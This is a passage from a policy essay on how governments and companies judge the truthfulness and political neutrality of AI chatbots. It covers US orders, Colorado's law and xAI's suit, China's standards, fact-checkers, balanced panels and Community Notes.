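A company can still sell a model with a partisan slant if it is open about it. The order forbids developers to build in partisan judgments on purpose unless a user asks for them or can readily see them, and companies can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order covers only the government's own purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everybody than to maintain two versions. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, points out that agencies will withhold contracts according to their own definitions of the two principles, and predicts that the order will promote censorship.

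In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply the order. His memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI", and doesn't explain how to determine whether an answer is true. It mostly tells agencies which documents to request. At a minimum, they must get the company's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

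For some uses, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use matched political requests. It can ask about any change the company made to comply with another government's rules, which would include a US state's. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

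Asking for evidence is a sensible start, and the memo recognises that the principles matter more for some products than others. A tool that summarises cyberattacks, for instance, needs accuracy more than political neutrality. But Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets companies evaluate themselves. The memo also doesn't specify who should decide whether a reported answer broke the rules. An official can report a true answer they dislike as easily as a false one, and a company that wants to keep its contract has a reason to change both.

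### "Truthful outputs" and Colorado's law

On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed a second order, this one on state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and the FTC to write its statement on accuracy. It also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. It names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results".

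Colorado had passed this law in 2024. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by those systems. Its definition of discrimination included unequal effects on a group as well as unequal treatment, but it exempted uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

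Whether such a law makes a model less truthful depends on what the company changes. Suppose a bank's program correctly estimates that an applicant has an 8% risk of defaulting on a loan. If the bank makes the program report 5% to avoid a lawsuit, the report is false. If the bank instead raises the highest risk it will accept from 7% to 9%, the applicant gets the loan and the program still reports 8%. The order's phrase "false results" describes only the first change.

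The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues in its comments to the FTC that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, not speech, so a law against discriminatory hiring can't be described as compelling false speech. It adds that unregulated systems are often inaccurate. One LinkedIn program recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that program would have made its recommendations more accurate. The ACLU's argument is weaker for a company that sells only scores, since altering the scores might be its easiest way to reduce unequal effects. The danger the order describes is therefore possible, but the order gives no example.

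Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, before the law took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues, among other things, that the law violates the right to free speech. xAI says the law forbids some discrimination but allows discrimination that increases diversity, and so would force Grok to adopt the state's views on racial justice. The Justice Department soon moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

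In its complaint, xAI describes Grok in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says it designed Grok to "answer to only evidence and reason", which sounds like the removal view. Later it says that building any model requires "important value judgments at every stage", which is much closer to the replacement view. It suggests that a developer in Oklahoma City could train a model to name a local star as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. This second description helps xAI in court because the more a model reflects its developer's judgments, the more its answers look like the developer's speech.

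xAI could reply that its main value judgment is to pursue the truth. But people would still need a way to tell whether Grok does so better than its competitors, and the complaint's examples show how difficult that can be. In one of them, a blogger told four chatbots that he needed petrol for his car from a station 100 feet away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Grok said to drive and the other three said to walk. The complaint attributes their answers to "some form of eco-bias", because some of them mentioned saving fuel. An ordinary mistake is at least as likely. The models may have treated this as a question about a short trip and forgotten that the car had to be at the pump.

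The complaint also cites a survey in which only Grok and one other system denied that a gun ban had reduced murders in any country. Grok argued, for example, that Australia's murder rate had simply continued an earlier trend. Murder figures alone can't settle that causal claim, so citing Grok's answer as evidence of neutrality assumes that the answer is right.

The courts may never decide whether Colorado's original law made models less truthful. Under an arrangement described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the state's attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to suspend it. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado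 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. PPC Land reports that the FTC still says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but in early October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. The new version lets a rejected applicant learn that a program influenced the decision, without requiring Colorado to specify what an unbiased program would have decided.

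### China's standard and its tests

China's government sets a standard for what models may say and requires companies to test their models against it. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must not generate content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under the same rules, they must also prevent discrimination and make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

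An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, which is a sensible change because no developer could have guaranteed that all generated content would be true and accurate.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, sets numerical thresholds for the rules. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse to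 discuss politics at all.

These tests are much more precise than anything in the American orders, but a model can pass them and still be inaccurate. The document lists violations of socialist values as a general risk but treats inaccuracy mainly as a risk for sensitive services such as medical advice. The two aims also conflict. A truthful answer about how many people the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would say that estimates vary widely and that the government has prevented an open investigation. Giving that answer would be dangerous for a Chinese company. DeepSeek's statement about Taiwan is what one would expect from a company in that position.

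The American order and the Chinese rules both demand truth and list unwelcome ideas, but errors in China's standard are much harder to correct. An American company can keep a slant by disclosing it, or give up federal contracts, and anyone can criticise the order in public or challenge it in court. A Chinese company can't avoid the socialist values by publishing its system prompt, and a historian who publicly disputed the official account of 1989 would risk prison.

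### Whether a government may judge accuracy

The FTC's draft statement goes further than the order on purchases because it covers products sold to everyone. In their comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that this would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency observes that newspapers promise to report the truth and that readers rely on this promise. It then orders any newspaper that secretly puts ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that most Americans would call this censorship, and they see no reason to treat a chatbot differently.

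They also warn that a future Commission with different politics could use the same power against model outputs about climate science, vaccines or American history. They rely on a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court said it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

The groups still accept part of the Commission's case. They want it to pursue companies that make false claims about their products, and they cite its past actions over an inaccurate detector of AI-written text and a chatbot advertised as a substitute for a lawyer. They agree that complying with a state law is no excuse for breaking a valid federal one. They think the government may well be entitled to set conditions for the models it buys, and they support rules that make companies disclose plain facts.

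The ACLU likewise argues that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about what a model says but not discrimination in hiring or housing. On that view, a state could ban a discriminatory screening tool but couldn't dictate what a chatbot says about racism. The privacy group EPIC (2026) reverses the Commission's reasoning, arguing that a company that ignored state AI laws would be more likely to deceive its customers than one that obeyed them.

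The objection is strongest when a company's promise is vague. If a company advertises that its chatbot gives the correct dose of a medicine 99% of the time, and tests show that it does so 90% of the time, a regulator can prove the advertisement false by comparing the answers with a medical reference. But suppose the company advertises a "truth-seeking" chatbot, which says that past discrimination is the main cause of today's wealth gap between black and white Americans. To prove deception, the regulator would first have to decide what caused the gap. Officials who answer to a president of any party are badly placed to do that.

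xAI and the digital rights groups make the same free-speech argument, xAI against a state with a Democratic governor and the groups against a Republican administration. If the courts accept it in both cases, most decisions about a model's output on disputed subjects will stay with its developer. Those subjects could still have accurate answers, but the government couldn't impose the answers it prefers.

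### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are journalists who research individual claims and publish a verdict with their sources. A developer could use their verdicts to train a model or to test its answers. People who specialise in evidence would then decide what counts as true, and readers can inspect their reasoning and ask for a correction.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue that fact-checking is much less sound than it looks. They say fact-checkers choose statements without a clear rule, give a single verdict to statements that contain several facts, and rate causal claims and predictions as though anyone could look up the answer. A mayor might say, for example, "My tax cut created 2,000 jobs and will create 5,000 more." A fact-checker can compare the number of new jobs with official records, but whether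 the tax cut created them is a causal question, and nobody can yet check the prediction. One label, such as "mostly true", hides these differences. Uscinski and Butler think fact-checkers assume political facts are unambiguous, and so mistake honest disagreement for lying.

Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that a few weak examples don't discredit fact-checking as a whole. Some political claims are plainly false, and she pointed out that separate organisations largely reached consistent verdicts on the same claims. This agreement is a good answer to the charge that the verdicts are arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that they are correct, since fact-checkers with similar training and similar sources could all make the same mistake.

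Later studies of agreement seem to contradict each other. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten received a verdict from both, and for those statements their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two fact-checkers agreed on 76% of statements and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. Researchers who classify texts usually want a higher kappa.

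Sian Lee and colleagues found in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes almost always agreed when they checked the same claim. The researchers collected 22,349 articles from the two sites and found 749 claims that both had checked. After they allowed for small differences in ratings, the sites contradicted each other only once.

The studies' results probably differ because they defined disagreement differently and looked at different kinds of claims. Lim found that the fact-checkers mostly agreed about outright truths and falsehoods but often differed over intermediate ratings such as "half true". Lee and colleagues set aside such small differences, and an internet rumour is often easier to judge than a politician's carefully worded claim. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a verdict of "false", but shouldn't treat the gap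 between "half true" and "mostly false" as a measurement.

Even if every verdict is correct, a model trained on fact-checks could learn a bias from how fact-checkers choose claims. Suppose they check 100 statements from one party and 50 from another, and half of each group are false. The training data would contain 50 false statements from the first party and 25 from the second, although the two parties were equally inaccurate. To avoid this, a developer would need to sample statements at random or adjust for the difference in numbers.

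### Politically balanced panels

People who suspect fact-checkers of a political slant might more readily trust a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, compared such panels with professionals. Three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans rated the articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence.

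The average correlation between the professionals' ratings was about 0.62, so they often disagreed about how accurate an article was. The average rating of a small, balanced panel of ordinary people matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched each other.

A panel can do better than most of its members because some of their mistakes cancel out. Suppose each person's rating has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two people. The typical error of the average of n people is

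σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

If each person's typical error (σ) is 2 points on a seven-point scale and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), a panel of 16 has a typical error of 0.5 points. If the errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.25, the panel's typical error is about 1.1 points, and adding more people can't bring it below 1 point. Balancing the panel by party helps with errors that push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, but not with misconceptions that both share, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack.

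Allen and colleagues used the fact-checkers' ratings as their standard, so the study shows that a panel can stand in for professionals but doesn't establish that either was right. Still, panels that were half Republican reached verdicts similar to the professionals', which weakens the suspicion that the professionals' verdicts merely reflected their politics.

A fair panel may find more fault with one side than the other. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group.

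The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so what looks like political bias may have another explanation. The difference in sharing remained when politically balanced panels, or even panels of only Republicans, judged the sites' quality. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023 that together covered 16 countries.

An even-handed rule can have this effect. Suppose a company suspends 20% of the people who often share false news, whatever their politics. If half of one group and a tenth of the other often do so, it will suspend 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. Twitter's suspensions may still have been unfair, because Mosleh and colleagues couldn't see why it had suspended each account. They also rated websites rather than individual articles, and a poor site can publish a true story. But their results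 show that unequal outcomes alone don't prove a rule is biased.

The same is true of a model that corrects its users. If it applies one standard to everybody and one party's supporters make more false claims about an election, it will correct those supporters more often. In Anderson's terms, it could be impartial without being neutral. A developer who trained it to correct both parties equally often would have to make it ignore some false claims or dispute some true ones. Which party's supporters make more false claims could change with the subject or the decade, so it would be a mistake to build this asymmetry into a model as a permanent fact about conservatives.

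### Community Notes

The Community Notes system on X, formerly Twitter, depends on agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X infers who tends to disagree with whom from how users have rated other notes, and doesn't ask about their politics.

The research paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022) explains the method, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

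r(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a general average, and iᵤ adjusts for users who rate every note generously. The term fᵤ · fₙ captures the part of a rating that comes from a user and a note leaning the same way. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's appeal to users on both sides. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone only if iₙ is at least 0.40.

Suppose the raters form two camps, one with f = +1 and the other with f = −1. Suppose also that μ is 0.3 and no rater is especially generous. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The example ignores some adjustments that the real program makes.

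| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first camp (900 people) who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Share of the second camp (100 people) who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| Share of all raters who find it helpful | 82% | 79% |
| The note's lean (fₙ) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Appeal across the divide (iₙ) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A would win an ordinary vote, but its lean explains most of its support. This approach is close to Stray's maximum equal approval and makes it hard for a large group to publish its opinions as corrections.

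The notes that pass this test seem reliable. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The system more often fails by not showing accurate notes. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. X had not shown those notes to everyone on 74% of the posts. If one camp rejects a correction because it embarrasses their candidate, the correction stays hidden even if the evidence for it is strong.

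Requiring agreement doesn't produce equal numbers of corrections for both parties either. Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand reported in 2025 that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

X publishes the program and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and look for mistakes. But the method would be hard to transfer to a chatbot, which can't simply leave a question unanswered the way X can leave a post without a note. If the chatbot treated every claim that lacked cross-party agreement as unresolved, it would have the same problem that maximum equal approval has with vaccines and autism. Cross-party agreement works better as a reason for a model to state a claim confidently than as a requirement for doing so.

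### What companies decide and what outsiders could check

A company that used fact-checkers or panels would still have a lot of power, because it would choose whom to ask, which claims to show them and how strongly to reward the model for following their verdicts. If a panel judged 10,000 claims, the model would still have to answer millions of other questions, and its training would determine how it generalised from the verdicts to those questions. Companies can also change a model overnight, as xAI has done with Grok's instructions. A company's errors may also favour its commercial interests, for instance if users prefer flattering answers or an important customer dislikes a subject.

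Competition corrects some of these errors, because a company can lose customers if its chatbot is obviously wrong. It works less well when users can't recognise the error or prefer it to the truth. Outsiders need information to find these less obvious errors, and which information they need depends on the error they suspect.

| Suspicion | Information that would help to check it |
|---|---|
| The company told the model to favour one side | Every system prompt, with the dates on which it changed |
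| The raters shared one outlook | Their instructions, and how the company recruited them |
| The corpus leaves out one side's evidence | Its sources, and the filters' rules and blocklists |
| An update made the answers less accurate | Access to the earlier version for the same tests |
| The company chose a test that its model would pass | The questions, the full answers and the grading rules |

xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which is useful because readers can question the instructions. One prompt, quoted in xAI's complaint, tells Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". A reader can ask why the instruction singles out the media and not, say, politicians or posts on X, and whether looking for every side would make Grok give too much weight to a claim that the evidence has refuted. xAI presents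 these instructions as part of its search for truth, but a reader can accept that aim and still think the instructions are a poor way to pursue it.

Other kinds of disclosure are currently less informative. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF favour "model cards", which summarise a model's properties much as a food label does for food, but acknowledge that companies haven't agreed on what to include. The groups would wait before requiring companies to publish benchmark scores, because reviews have found that many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. A company could still use a benchmark to support a claim it chose to make about its model.

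The groups also distinguish between requiring a company to publish facts and requiring it to describe its own bias. The law may treat the two differently, and facts are more useful. If a company announced that its model leaned slightly to the left, readers would have to trust the company's idea of the centre, but they could use their own to judge published questions and the model's answers.

Companies may resist even factual disclosure. xAI has also sued to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

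### Matching the judge to the dispute

None of these candidates is the best judge of every question, even about a single law. Suppose a city has raised its minimum wage and users ask a chatbot about the result.

| What people disagree about | Who could settle it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the law took effect | Anyone who consults the official record | The record may contain a mistake |
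| Whether the mayor misquoted the unemployment rate | A fact-checker | Fact-checkers may examine the mayor's speeches and ignore those of the mayor's opponents |
| Whether the law reduced employment | Economists, though perhaps only within a range | Their studies may share a faulty assumption |
| Whether a summary treats both sides fairly | A politically balanced panel | Both sides may share a misconception |
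| Whether higher wages for some justify fewer jobs for others | Nobody, as a question of fact | The chatbot may present a value judgment as a finding |

Voters and their representatives can settle the last question for the city by keeping or repealing the law, but people who lose the vote can still disagree about what is fair. A government can also decide what companies may do, such as whether a lender may consider an applicant's sex, and a court can decide whether a company broke a specific promise. But neither a government nor a court can change the city law's effect on employment by declaring what it was.

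A company could follow the table and use different judges for different questions, but it would first have to sort the questions. The date of the law is easy to sort, but its effect on employment is much harder, because people have a reason to call the question settled or open depending on whether they like the economists' estimate. If the company published how it had sorted the questions, as Hall recommends, economists could object when it treated a well-supported estimate as opinion, and voters could object when it treated a question about fairness as one that economists had answered.
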